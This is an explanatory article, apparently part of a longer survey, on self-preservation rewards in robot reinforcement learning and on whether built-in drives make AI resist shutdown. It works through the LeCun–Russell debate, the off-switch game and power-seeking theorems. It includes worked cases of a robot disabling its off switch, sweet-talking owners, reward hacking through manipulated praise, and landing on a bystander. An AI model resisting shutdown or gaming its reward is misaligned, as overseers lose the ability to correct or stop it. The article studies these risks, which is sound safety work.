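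*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) tries to avoid this by splitting the work between two policies. The first learns to cross difficult terrain without accounting for heat. The second learns to adjust the first one's commands, using a thermal model in the simulator. The aim is to limit the robot's performance only when it is hot.

### Falling with less damage

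Some falls are unavoidable, so a few groups have trained humanoids to fall well. Going limp is a poor way to fall. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a Unitree G1 had higher accelerations and joint forces when its motors produced no torque than with any other method compared. The force on its base rose above 400 newtons several times, more than the robot's weight.

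A reward for falling safely has to account for which parts are easily damaged. Suppose a robot can land with 200 newtons on its head or 800 on its forearms. A reward that only penalizes total force favours landing on the head. If the designer weights force on the head ten times as heavily, because the sensors there are fragile and expensive, the penalties become 2,000 and 800, and the robot puts out its arms. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that human habits are only a partial guide to these weights. People can sacrifice an arm or a leg to save the head, but a robot's metal limbs absorb impacts badly and do not heal. The paper's policy learned to brace its upper arms in a triangle, which spread the impact over several motors and parts, and to spread its legs to lower its body before impact. It also shielded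 its head, torso and pelvis.

A term like this could easily make a robot avoid walking. *SafeFall* (2025) does not apply it to walking. A small network monitors the robot's state and predicts falls, and a separate protective policy stays inactive until the network predicts that a fall is unavoidable. The protective policy then takes over to limit damage to fragile parts. Tests on a full-scale G1 included falls off a step, backward and sideways falls, and falls caused by a rope while the robot ran at 3 metres per second. The robot fared significantly better than in unprotected falls.

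The arrangement depends on the predictor. If it checks the robot fifty times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, the robot will throw itself down for no reason every 200 seconds on average. If it triggers only when a fall is certain, the protective policy may have too little time to move the arms. Still, the design shows that a self-preservation reward doesn't have to compete with the task at every step. The walking policy can still move boldly because its reward doesn't depend on how gently the robot lands.

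### Learning what to fear

All these rewards require the designer to know what damages the robot and to have a formula for it. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016), the designer only has to recognize a catastrophe after it has happened, and the agent learns which situations lead to one.

The method was meant to prevent a form of forgetting. An agent that has learned to stay away from a cliff stops collecting experience of cliffs. Its network keeps training on recent data, which contains no falls, and eventually forgets that falling is bad. The agent then returns to the edge. A larger penalty for falling doesn't help, because the network forgets that as well.

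The remedy is a second network, the fear model. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the program files the last few situations before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe, and it keeps the dangerous ones permanently. The fear model learns to estimate the probability *F* that a situation will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. The agent then learns from the altered reward

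$$r' = r - \lambda\, F(s')$$

where λ, the fear factor, sets how much fear counts. It rises gradually from zero, because training is steadier that way.

In one test, a player on a hill earned more the higher it stood but died if it went over the top. An ordinary agent learned to stop short of the edge, but later lost that behavior and always walked uphill. With a fear factor of 40 and a radius of 5 steps, every agent stopped dying within 14 episodes. In another test, the agent balanced a pole on a cart. Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20 steps there because, with 5, the pole was already past saving by the time the fear model reacted. A short radius can cause the same problem on a robot, since 5 steps last only a tenth of a second at fifty steps a second.

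Fear did not always reduce deaths. In the video game *Seaquest*, fearful agents died about as often as ordinary ones but scored more. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the fearful agents had learned to trade lives for points.

They also proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of fear. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the best policy would spend at most a share ε of its time in dangerous situations, then an agent with an accurate fear model loses at most λε per step. For their video games, with λ = 0.5, an ε of 1 percent allows a loss of 0.005. For the hill, with λ = 40, it allows a loss of 0.4, a large part of the maximum reward. A robot that climbs stairs spends most of its time a few steps away from a fall, so its ε is close to 1 and the limit is too loose to be useful.

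None of these experiments used a robot. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues the idea with agents that recall earlier encounters to estimate a level of fear. Government Technology's *Do robots experience fear?* reports a study closer to robotics, in which a team including Andrea Usai of the Polytechnic University of Turin used reinforcement learning to imitate a fear response in a robot's navigation system. In simulation, the robot with the fear response took smoother and safer paths around obstacles than robots without it. The news item gives no figures, and a detour around every obstacle would also count as safe, so it is hard to tell how much time the caution added.

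### Keeping the battery near a set point

Fear suits sudden events, but a battery runs down slowly, and the right response at 70 percent charge differs from the right response at 10 percent. Animals face the same problem with food, water and body temperature. They keep these within narrow limits, which biologists call homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) turned homeostasis into a reward in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*.

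They define the drive, a narrower use of the word than elsewhere in this subject, as the distance of the body's state from its ideal state, the set point. The reward for an event is how much it reduces that distance:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1}), \qquad D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_i$ is the current level of one quantity, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and *n* and *m* shape the curve. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the squared distance from its set point. If the set point is a full battery, charging from 40 to 60 percent gives a reward of 60² − 40² = 2,000, while charging from 80 to 100 percent gives 20² = 400. The same amount of electricity gives five times the reward when the battery is lower, so the robot will interrupt its work to recharge when the battery is low but not when it is nearly full.

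Needs also compete. Suppose the robot's temperature is as far from its own set point as the charge is, at 60 units. Charging from 40 to 60 percent now earns

$$\sqrt{60^4 + 60^4} - \sqrt{40^4 + 60^4} \approx 1{,}150$$

instead of 2,000. A robot that is both hot and hungry cares less about food than one that is only hungry, and Keramati and Gutkin chose the form of the drive partly because animals behave this way.

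A reward for changes might seem to leave a loophole. A robot could drain its battery and recharge it again and again, as the bicycle in the third section rode in circles. It gains nothing by this, because each drain costs at least as much as the recharge brings in. Adding up the discounted rewards over an endless run gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1 - \gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

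The first part depends only on where the robot started. To make the total large, the robot has to keep the second part small by staying close to the set point. Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that seeking the reward and keeping the body stable are therefore the same objective. This holds only with discounting, because at γ = 1 the second part vanishes, and a robot that lets its battery run nearly flat before recharging does as well as one that keeps it full.

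The algebra also shows how rewarding changes in D differs from penalising the robot by D at every step. With the per-step penalty, a hungry robot can stop the penalties by running out of power, which is the same problem as the beginner's fall. With the reward for changes, ending an episode at a given distance from the set point gives the same total reward as staying at that distance forever, so the robot gains nothing by dying. This may be one reason why rewards based on the change in drive performed best among several definitions in Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues' *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021).

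Homeostatic rewards can teach a learner to act before it has a need. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals repeatedly received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a warning signal. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the signal came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently been warming up in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response. A robot could learn to charge before a long climb in the same way.

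Naoto Yoshida and his co-workers have worked towards applying the idea to robots. In their simulations, the body has to move to find food, and whole-body movement emerges from low-level motor control with no reward for moving. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, worked on extending the method from small problems to rich sensory input and continuous motor control. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports, from Yoshida's earlier work, that a reward for catching food does not produce homeostatic behaviour, because the reward is the same for the hundredth meal as for the first. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) cites a 2024 preprint by Yoshida and his co-workers on producing integrated robot behaviour in this way.

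A robot can also keep itself charged without learning. In *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018), a robot had to keep its charge and temperature within limits by moving between two lamps, and it worked on another task without running low on charge. The paper compares this approach with a plain threshold rule, which an engineer can write in one line and which switches to charging when the level drops below a fixed value. Any homeostatic reward for a battery has to outperform this kind of rule.

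### Preferring the familiar

The set points so far came from a designer. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, let the agent's own history supply them. Their reward is high when the present situation resembles those the agent has already met in the current episode:

$$r_t = \log p_{t-1}(s_t)$$

Here *p* is a statistical model of the episode so far, which the program updates after every step. This reward is nearly the reverse of a curiosity bonus. Suppose the model is a normal distribution, and a robot's trunk has been about 1 metre above the ground, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Staying at that height earns a reward of 1.4, and dropping to 30 centimetres earns −23. The reward therefore strongly favours staying up, although nobody specified a penalty for falling. Keramati and Gutkin had already noted that one can read their drive as surprise. With a normal distribution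 the two match closely, since the penalty grows with the squared distance from the average.

Berseth and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that could move only in a vertical plane. In one task it started out sliding towards a cliff and learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. In another it stood on a pedestal while the simulator pushed it and threw objects at it, and it learned to stay on reliably. It fell less often in every task. Agents with curiosity bonuses jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, because falling produced more varied situations.

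On a small platform moving backwards at 1 metre per second, a reward for familiar situations did not produce a good walking gait by itself. It worked better when combined with a curiosity bonus for novel ones. The two rewards are compatible because they measure novelty against different histories. The curiosity bonus compared each situation with everything the agent had ever encountered, so it encouraged the agent to try new ways of staying on the platform. The familiarity reward compared each situation only with the current episode, and it favoured whichever of those ways worked.

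Berseth and colleagues also added their reward to an ordinary one for walking. The humanoid learned substantially faster and fell less. It improved further when they started the model with eight short recordings of walking, so that walking already counted as familiar.

All of this works only if the world keeps disturbing the robot. On a quiet floor, the most predictable thing the robot can do is lie down and stay there. After a fall, its model also soon treats lying down as normal. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that their method may settle on trivial behaviour in static environments, and that measuring surprise over long periods remains a challenge. A working robot doesn't learn in separate episodes, so its model would need a rule for how much of the past to treat as normal.

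### What caution costs

Homeostatic rewards also make a robot timid, like the robot that stands still to keep its alive bonus and the quadruped that walks carefully on cool motors. The reward is the reduction in the squared distance from full charge, so at 60 percent charge, a certain gain of 20 points earns 40² − 20² = 1,200. An even chance of gaining 40 points or nothing has the same average gain in charge, but earns an average of only 800, half of 1,600. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, count this risk aversion among the theory's successes because animals show it. It may be a drawback for an owner who wants the robot to try the more distant charger.

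The size of a self-preservation term determines which risks the robot accepts. For example, a robot might earn 50 points for a delivery that it completes only if it doesn't fall on the way. With an alive bonus of 1 and γ = 0.99, a fall loses the robot 100 points, so it should accept the job if its chance of falling is below 33 percent. If the designer raises γ to 0.999 to help the robot plan further ahead, a fall loses it 1,000 points, and it should refuse the same job at any risk above about 5 percent. The robot becomes more cautious even though the alive bonus is the same and nobody decided to value the robot more.

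The end of an episode can also make a robot reckless. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that stop collecting rewards once their budget runs out. They give the example of an assistant with a budget of 10 and one answer left to give:

| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average with losses capped at 10 |
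|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent chooses the extreme answer because it can't lose more than it has, and its user bears the rest of the loss. With more time ahead, the same agent may become too cautious, since surviving lets it collect future rewards. The work is theoretical and not about robots, but a robot whose episode ends with a fall is in the same position. Once it is sure to fall, nothing that happens afterwards, including where it lands, affects its return.

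A reward for falling gently can endanger people nearby, because it measures the force on the robot, and a person is softer than a concrete floor. If the penalty is 10 for landing on concrete and 4 for landing on a bystander, the robot can be expected to land on the bystander. Its designer may never have thought of this case, because people rarely appear in simulators built for practising falls. An added penalty for harming others would change the robot's choice only if it were greater than 6, the difference between the two penalties. This example is an inference from the formula, not a report of an accident. A reward for continuing to run might also lead a robot to resist being switched off, which is the subject of the next section.

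### Limits instead of motives

Many of these problems arise because a self-preservation reward keeps increasing as the robot gets safer, even when it is already safe enough. A penalty of 0.01 per degree rewards a robot for cooling its motors from 60 to 50 °C, even if they can run at 80 °C without harm. An engineer can instead set 80 °C as a limit. Below that limit, temperature does not affect how the robot's behavior is scored, so the robot can put all its effort into the task.

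The simplest limits apply to the robot's commands. Seo and colleagues limit each joint's command to the distance between its default position and its mechanical limit. The robot can't exceed this bound, so it doesn't have to learn to respect it. But the motor controller pushes harder the further away the target angle is, so a tight bound on the angle also limits torque, which the robot may need. Seo and colleagues recommend removing the bounds if a robot can't produce enough torque, and found that their own training was stable without them once they had settled the other details.

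Heat and contact forces depend on many commands together, so the limit has to be part of the learning problem. The usual way to write it is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $c_t$ measures the strain at each step, for example the torque above a safe level, and *d* is the amount the designer will tolerate. A common way to solve this brings back a penalty, λc, but lets the program set its weight:

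$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

Here *C* is the total strain measured in the latest round of training and η is a small step size. While the robot exceeds the limit, λ grows and strain is penalised more heavily. Once the robot is well within the limit, λ shrinks towards zero, and the penalty shrinks with it. The designer has to choose *d*, which has a physical meaning, but no longer has to guess how many points of walking reward a degree of heat is worth.

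Such limits also have weaknesses. The one above restricts an average, so a robot can obey it while taking one violent step among a thousand gentle ones, and that step may strip a gear. A limit enforced by the hardware applies to every step, but it can take effect at a bad moment. When a motor gets too hot, the robot's built-in protection interferes with its movement, and a quadruped that loses a leg motor halfway up the stairs may fall. The policy therefore has to practise with the limit in force so that it learns to slow down before reaching it, which brings back some of the caution. The overheating penalty that made a quadruped too cautious was itself adapted from a barrier function, a tool designed for enforcing limits.

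For bystanders, a limit on contact force has one clear advantage over a penalty for damage to the robot. It can cover the force that the robot exerts on anything it touches, whether it lands on a carpet or a person. It offers much less protection once the robot is falling, because gravity then sets most of the force, and limiting the commands cannot stop a 35-kilogram metal robot from falling.

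## Do built-in drives make a robot harder to switch off?

Turning a robot off ends its reward for staying charged or upright, but it also ends nearly every other reward. This is why Omohundro's chess robot, from the first section, had a reason to stop people from unplugging it even though it had no built-in drive to survive. Researchers disagree about whether permanent drives make this problem worse, and about how easily engineers could prevent it.

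### LeCun's hard-wired drives

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposes a robot whose permanent drives sit in a module called the intrinsic cost. The paper describes a vision for future machines and doesn't test the drives on a robot.

The module scores the robot's discomfort in every situation. The robot tries to keep this cost low, so it works like a reward with its sign reversed. LeCun suggests lowering the cost when a legged robot stands up, has a full energy supply or meets something new. Overloaded limbs, dangerous heat and a low battery would raise it. He also lists social drives, such as enjoying people's praise and disliking their pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary from his employer, adds damage to the robot and breaches of hard-coded rules to the things that raise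 the cost.

The total cost of a situation *s* is

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

Each $IC_i$ is a fixed drive. Each $TC_j$ is part of a trainable critic, which predicts future discomfort much as the critic in the first section predicts future reward. The robot stores each situation together with its intrinsic cost. The critic later looks up an old situation, finds the cost some time δ afterwards, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared error:

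$$\big(IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau)\big)^2$$

Another module, the configurator, sets the weights *u* and *v* to suit each task. Suppose a robot with a low battery can go to its charger, at a hunger cost of 0.1, or explore a new room, at a hunger cost of 0.8 and a curiosity cost of −0.5. With both weights at 1, the total cost is 0.1 for charging and 0.3 for exploring, so the robot charges. If the configurator doubles the weight on curiosity, the total cost of exploring falls to −0.2 and the robot explores.

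To choose an action, the robot uses its world model to predict the results of a sequence of actions, then changes the sequence to lower the predicted cost. It carries out the first action or two and plans again. By contrast, the Go1's reward shaped its policy during training, and the trained policy runs without any reward. LeCun's robot would use its drives whenever it planned. If its world model had learned what an off switch does, the robot could find a way to avoid one, even if nobody had rewarded it for that.

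LeCun wants the intrinsic cost closed to learning and outside modification, to keep the robot from drifting towards bad behaviour. A robot that could edit its own hunger cost might set it to zero instead of charging. But a drive can change even if its formula is fixed, because the formula's inputs come from a perception module that learns. If retraining changes what an input represents, a penalty for heat could become a penalty for bright light.

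### Hunger, pain and curiosity as reasons to resist

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in 2023 that three of these drives would work against human control. If people might not recharge a robot with a hunger drive, it could sweet-talk them or get into a position where it can recharge without permission. For a robot that avoids pain, people are a risk because they might hurt it or fail to protect it. A curious robot risks being left with nothing new to do. In all three cases, the robot does better with more control over its situation, and switching it off takes that control away.

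Designers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes doubts that this would be enough. He thinks that curiosity may be essential for a machine with a broad understanding of the world to work at all, and that ordinary goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same reasons to resist being switched off. His claim about curiosity doesn't apply to walking robots, most of which learn without a curiosity bonus.

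One suggestion is that a robot needs curiosity only early on, and that its designers can turn the curiosity off later, like a bonus that fades during training. LeCun's design allows this, because the configurator could set curiosity's weight to zero without changing the drive itself. But the robot would then have no drive to explore if its owner moved it to a new building. Turning the weight back up would help, but the configurator is part of the robot, so the designer would need some assurance that it raised the weight only when people wanted it to. LeCun still thinks future machines should have curiosity. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes it as trying actions whose outcome the system can't predict reliably, which is close to the disagreement bonus.

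LeCun's social drives might help, since a robot that disliked human pain would have a reason not to hurt anyone who reached for its switch. Byrnes doubts that anyone knows how to write such a drive. He imagines people labelling video frames for joy, praise and pain, a network learning to predict the labels, and engineers freezing that network and building it into the intrinsic cost. The robot could then score very well by keeping people strapped to beds on a heroin drip while they thanked it. It could also make films of happy people and adjust the images until the network gave absurdly high scores.

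This is reward hacking by a machine that can search for flaws in its own reward. Christiano and colleagues limited reward hacking by collecting new human judgements during training, but a frozen network can't learn from them. Neither Byrnes nor LeCun offered experimental evidence, and Byrnes had to guess at the details because LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases. Byrnes's objection therefore applies to one plausible version of those drives, and another version might do better.

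### Fetching the coffee

LeCun had already debated machines and survival in September 2019, after he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in a *Scientific American* article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others replied on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that many different goals lead to the same intermediate goals, such as staying on.

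Russell described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best policy is to press the button. Russell stressed that nobody had given this robot a survival instinct or a wish for power.

Pressing the button in his problem costs the robot nothing. A milder version shows what happens when resistance has a price. Let the coffee be worth 1, let *p* be the chance that somebody switches the robot off before it delivers, and let *c* be the cost of disabling the switch, for example in lost time. The robot's expected reward is

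$$\text{leave the switch alone: } 1 - p \qquad\qquad \text{disable it: } 1 - c$$

The robot does better by disabling the switch when *p*, its chance of being switched off, is greater than *c*, its loss from disabling the switch. If *p* is 5 percent, the robot would accept a loss of 0.01 but not one of 0.2. Russell's result is the case where *c* is zero, so any risk of being switched off is enough reason to disable the switch.

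Zador objected that attacking people is a poor strategy for any robot that isn't all-powerful, because people might retaliate or build protector robots. He was arguing, in effect, that *c* is large. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem and that the result still held in the original one. Both points are correct. The value of *c* is probably large for violence but may be close to zero for putting a piece of tape over the switch.

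Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. This did not reassure Russell, who saw a robot that nobody can switch off as one of the things to avoid.

### After the coffee arrives

LeCun first replied in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can turn it off then. He is right in the toy problem, because the robot has no reward left to collect and so no reason to disable the switch if doing so carries any penalty. But the reply depends on the job being over. A robot that serves an office all day still has more coffee to deliver, so it may still gain by disabling the switch.

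A built-in survival drive removes even this limited protection. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from the debate. Suppose the robot also gets 0.01 for every step on which it is running. With γ = 0.99, staying on is worth

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.99^2 \times 0.01 + \dots = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99} = 1$$

This equals the reward for delivering the coffee, and it never runs out. An hour after the delivery, the robot would still lose a future reward of 1 if it were switched off. If somebody is about to press the switch, the robot gets more reward by disabling the switch whenever doing so reduces its reward by less than 1.

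The general rule is that the robot disables the switch when *p* times the value of staying on is greater than *c*. The table gives that value, treating the coffee as if the robot were about to deliver it:

| Robot's reward | Before the coffee | After the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee only | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee and survival, γ = 0.99 | 2 | 1 |
| Coffee and survival, γ = 0.999 | 11 | 10 |

Over the longer horizon, rewards of 0.01 add up to most of what the robot would lose if switched off, even though each is small compared with the reward of 1 for the coffee.

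A short horizon, such as the Go1's hundred steps (two seconds), gives a robot less reason to resist being switched off. If the owner switches the robot off about once a day at an unpredictable moment, the chance at any step is about 1 in 4.3 million. Disabling the switch then gains the robot only about 0.00002 in expected reward, which almost any inconvenience outweighs. Disabling the switch becomes worthwhile when the robot can tell that a hand is moving towards it, or when each step is a decision that lasts a minute, so that a hundred steps cover more than an hour and a half.

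The form of the drive matters as well as its size. With Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward, a fully charged robot has nothing more to gain by staying on. At 60 percent charge, it can still gain up to 1,600 in reward by staying on until it recharges. An owner could therefore safely turn the robot off after it recharges, as LeCun suggested doing after the coffee. But a designer who rewards the robot at every step for having a full battery gives it a permanent reason to stay on.

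Whether a robot resists being switched off can also depend on whether its drives produce positive or negative costs. If LeCun's robot felt only discomfort, which is a positive cost, and its designer gave the switched-off state a cost of zero, the robot would lose nothing by being turned off and might even seek it, much as a robot early in training falls over to escape its penalties. But LeCun also allows negative costs, which stand for pleasure, and a robot that expects pleasure would lose it by being switched off.

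### Which motive is stronger?

LeCun also argued in the thread that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hard-wired ones. He reasoned that if dominating others were a useful step towards almost any goal, animals that don't live in groups, such as orangutans, should do it too, but they don't.

Another explanation is that orangutans live mostly alone, so they may have little to gain from dominating others, however well they pursue their goals. If so, their behaviour is weak evidence about a machine that needs to stay on to do its job.

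The relative strength of the two motives depends on the reward values. The simulated ant from the first section would lose as much reward by being switched off as by falling, so its instrumental motive is worth 100. A survival reward of 0.01 per step adds 1 to that. Once the coffee robot has made its delivery, its instrumental motive is worth 0, but the survival reward still adds 1. A drive therefore changes little while a robot has a long, highly rewarded task, and matters most when the task is finished, which is when people are most likely to want the robot off.

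### Brakes, repairs and guardian machines

LeCun's main answer to Russell was that engineers would add safeguards. Cars without brakes would kill people, he wrote, but nobody is stupid enough to build them. The simplest safeguard is a penalty *K* for tampering with the switch. The robot then disables it only when

$$p \times (\text{value of staying on}) > c + K$$

For the robot that only fetches coffee, staying on is never worth more than 1, so a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch is always enough. With the survival reward and γ = 0.999, the robot can still lose a reward of 10 after the delivery, and a penalty of 1 would deter it only if the risk of being switched off were low or disabling the switch already lost it a lot of reward. The designer needs a penalty of at least 11 to cover the time before the delivery as well, and has to raise it after any increase in γ or in the survival reward.

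A firm constraint avoids this weighing because no amount of reward makes up for breaking it. But it works only if the program can recognize when the constraint is broken. A rule against touching the switch doesn't stop a robot from standing with its switch against a wall, staying out of reach or persuading its owner to wait. Zador's remark that a powerful robot has countless ways to protect itself is therefore as much an objection to LeCun's safeguards as to Russell's example of a coffee robot that kills.

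Engineers could also try to make the robot indifferent to the switch. Rudin and colleagues do something similar when a training episode runs out of time, by adding the critic's estimate of the reward the robot will miss. If a designer did the same whenever somebody pressed the off switch, the robot would expect the same return whether it was switched off or left on, so it would have no reason to give up any reward to disable the switch. But the estimate has to be accurate. If staying on is worth 10 and the program adds 11, the robot gains by getting people to switch it off.

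In 2019 LeCun expected to correct any remaining mistakes as they appeared. He pointed out that engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, whereas societies can only influence people through education and laws. His example was Facebook, which he said had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun replied that Facebook had found the problem and fixed it, as any organization must.

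They agreed that designers make mistakes but disagreed about whether people could still correct one in a machine powerful enough to be a serious threat. LeCun's 2022 design makes his side harder to defend, because the rule that keeps the robot from rewriting its drives also hinders an engineer who wants to repair them. If nobody can modify the intrinsic cost, the owner of a robot with an excessive hunger drive has to rely on the configurator to reduce the drive's weight, or replace the module.

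As a last resort, LeCun suggested building a second machine designed only to neutralize the first. He thought the second machine would always win if the two had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on deep learning, understood Russell to be worried that such machines would be armed and could also have faulty objectives.

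Bengio mediated in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He thought the disagreement was mainly about whether people could make machines' objectives match human values. LeCun and Zador, he suggested, might be content with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk to humanity's survival. Bengio agreed with LeCun that designers have far more control over machines than over people. But he worried that somebody might release a dangerous system out of greed even if safe designs existed, and that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

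### A robot that isn't sure what people want

Russell's preferred solution in 2019 was to build machines that are uncertain about their objective. He had worked on a mathematical version of this with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Abbeel in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when *U* is negative. The expected values are

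$$\text{act: } \mathbb{E}[U] \qquad \text{switch off: } 0 \qquad \text{wait: } \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$$

If the person judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because it keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. For example, if *U* is equally likely to be +1 or −1, acting is worth 0 on average and waiting is worth 0.5. This robot leaves its off switch working because a person who uses it has information that the robot lacks.

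The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident or the person less reliable. If the robot is 90 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 0.8. Waiting is worth 0.9 if the person always decides correctly, and 0.9 − *e* if the person decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time. Waiting is therefore worth less than acting when the person is wrong more than 10 percent of the time.

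A survival reward weakens the result in another way. As an illustration that isn't in the original game, suppose the robot also gets *s* if it is still on at the end. Acting always keeps it on, so with even odds acting is worth 0 + *s*. Waiting keeps it on only half the time and is worth 0.5 × (1 + *s*):

| Survival reward *s* | Act at once | Wait for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
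| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Waiting is better for the robot only when *s* is less than 1. This limit doesn't depend on how likely the action is to be bad, as long as there is some chance that it is. Waiting changes the outcome only when the person would switch the robot off, and then the robot avoids a loss of 1 but gives up *s*. If a bad action did harm worth 5, the limit would be 5. A robot with a survival reward of 1 would therefore let people stop it before it did serious damage, but not before it spilled a drink, if the spill counted as a harm of 0.2.

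The coffee robot's reward of 0.01 per step was also worth 1 in total, the value at which this robot becomes indifferent. More uncertainty about what people want doesn't raise the limit. The robot waits to learn what the action is worth to the person, but its designer has already set what survival is worth to the robot.

### Do most goals favour staying on?

Russell's coffee problem is a single example, but *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. A switched-off robot has no options left, so the best policies usually avoid being switched off.

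In a small example, a robot's reward depends only on where it ends up. It can be off, or it can stay on and go to one of three rooms. The values 5, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the top value in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the best policy is to stay on. With 99 rooms and a different value for every outcome, being off would be best in only 1 assignment in 100.

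A survival drive would remove the exceptions. If the designer adds 3 to every outcome in which the robot is on, being off is worth at most 5, while the best room is then worth at least 6. The robot stays on in all 24 cases. (This extension is again only an illustration.)

The theorem counts reward functions, but engineers don't pick theirs at random. They could write one that gives a high reward for being off when asked, so "most" isn't the probability that a real robot will resist. The result does show, as Russell had claimed, that staying on can be the best policy without any survival instinct.

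The theorem also describes optimal policies, which trained robots rarely have. Turner has since warned against treating a reward function as a description of a trained system's goals. In training, a reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. A policy that never encountered an off switch in training has had no chance to learn to protect one, even if doing so would increase its reward.

LeCun made a related point in 2019 when he said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, because systems were trained first and then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. That is still true of the Go1's policy, but not of the planning robot LeCun proposed three years later. The theorem is therefore more relevant to his design than to most of the robots in earlier sections, although a planner with a poor world model would also fall well short of the optimum.

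### Goals, or no goals at all?

By the end of 2025, Bengio had proposed removing goals from AI altogether. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes Scientist AI, a research programme that aims to build AI that understands the world without wanting anything in it. Bengio compares this to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict what will happen but don't favour any outcome. Fortune (2026) reports that such a system would have no goals of its own and would not try to please or persuade its users.

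Bengio is concerned about motives that nobody chose. He told the World Economic Forum (2026) that current AI systems have goals "that we did not put in", and compared training them to raising a tiger cub without knowing what the adult will be like. In another interview with the Forum, he said that self-preservation is starting to appear in AI systems.

LeCun answered Bengio in February 2026, in a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), an entry on a personal blog. According to the post, Bengio had said at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal. LeCun disagreed completely, arguing that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed that language models are unsafe, but for the opposite reason, that they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training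 text. He would build machines that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails they must obey. Both men's words are second-hand here, LeCun's through the blog and Bengio's through LeCun, although LeCun's summary fits what Bengio had said in his own talk.

LeCun is right that a robot needs a rule for choosing its actions. A system that only predicts can work out that certain joint angles will lead to a fall, but something still has to choose the next angles fifty times a second. Bengio's predictor could not run a walking robot by itself, but it could help check the robot's plans. A separate program might use it to estimate how likely each plan is to block the off switch, and reject any plan above 1 chance in 1,000. The predictor would get no reward for keeping the robot on, so it would have no incentive to underestimate the risk.

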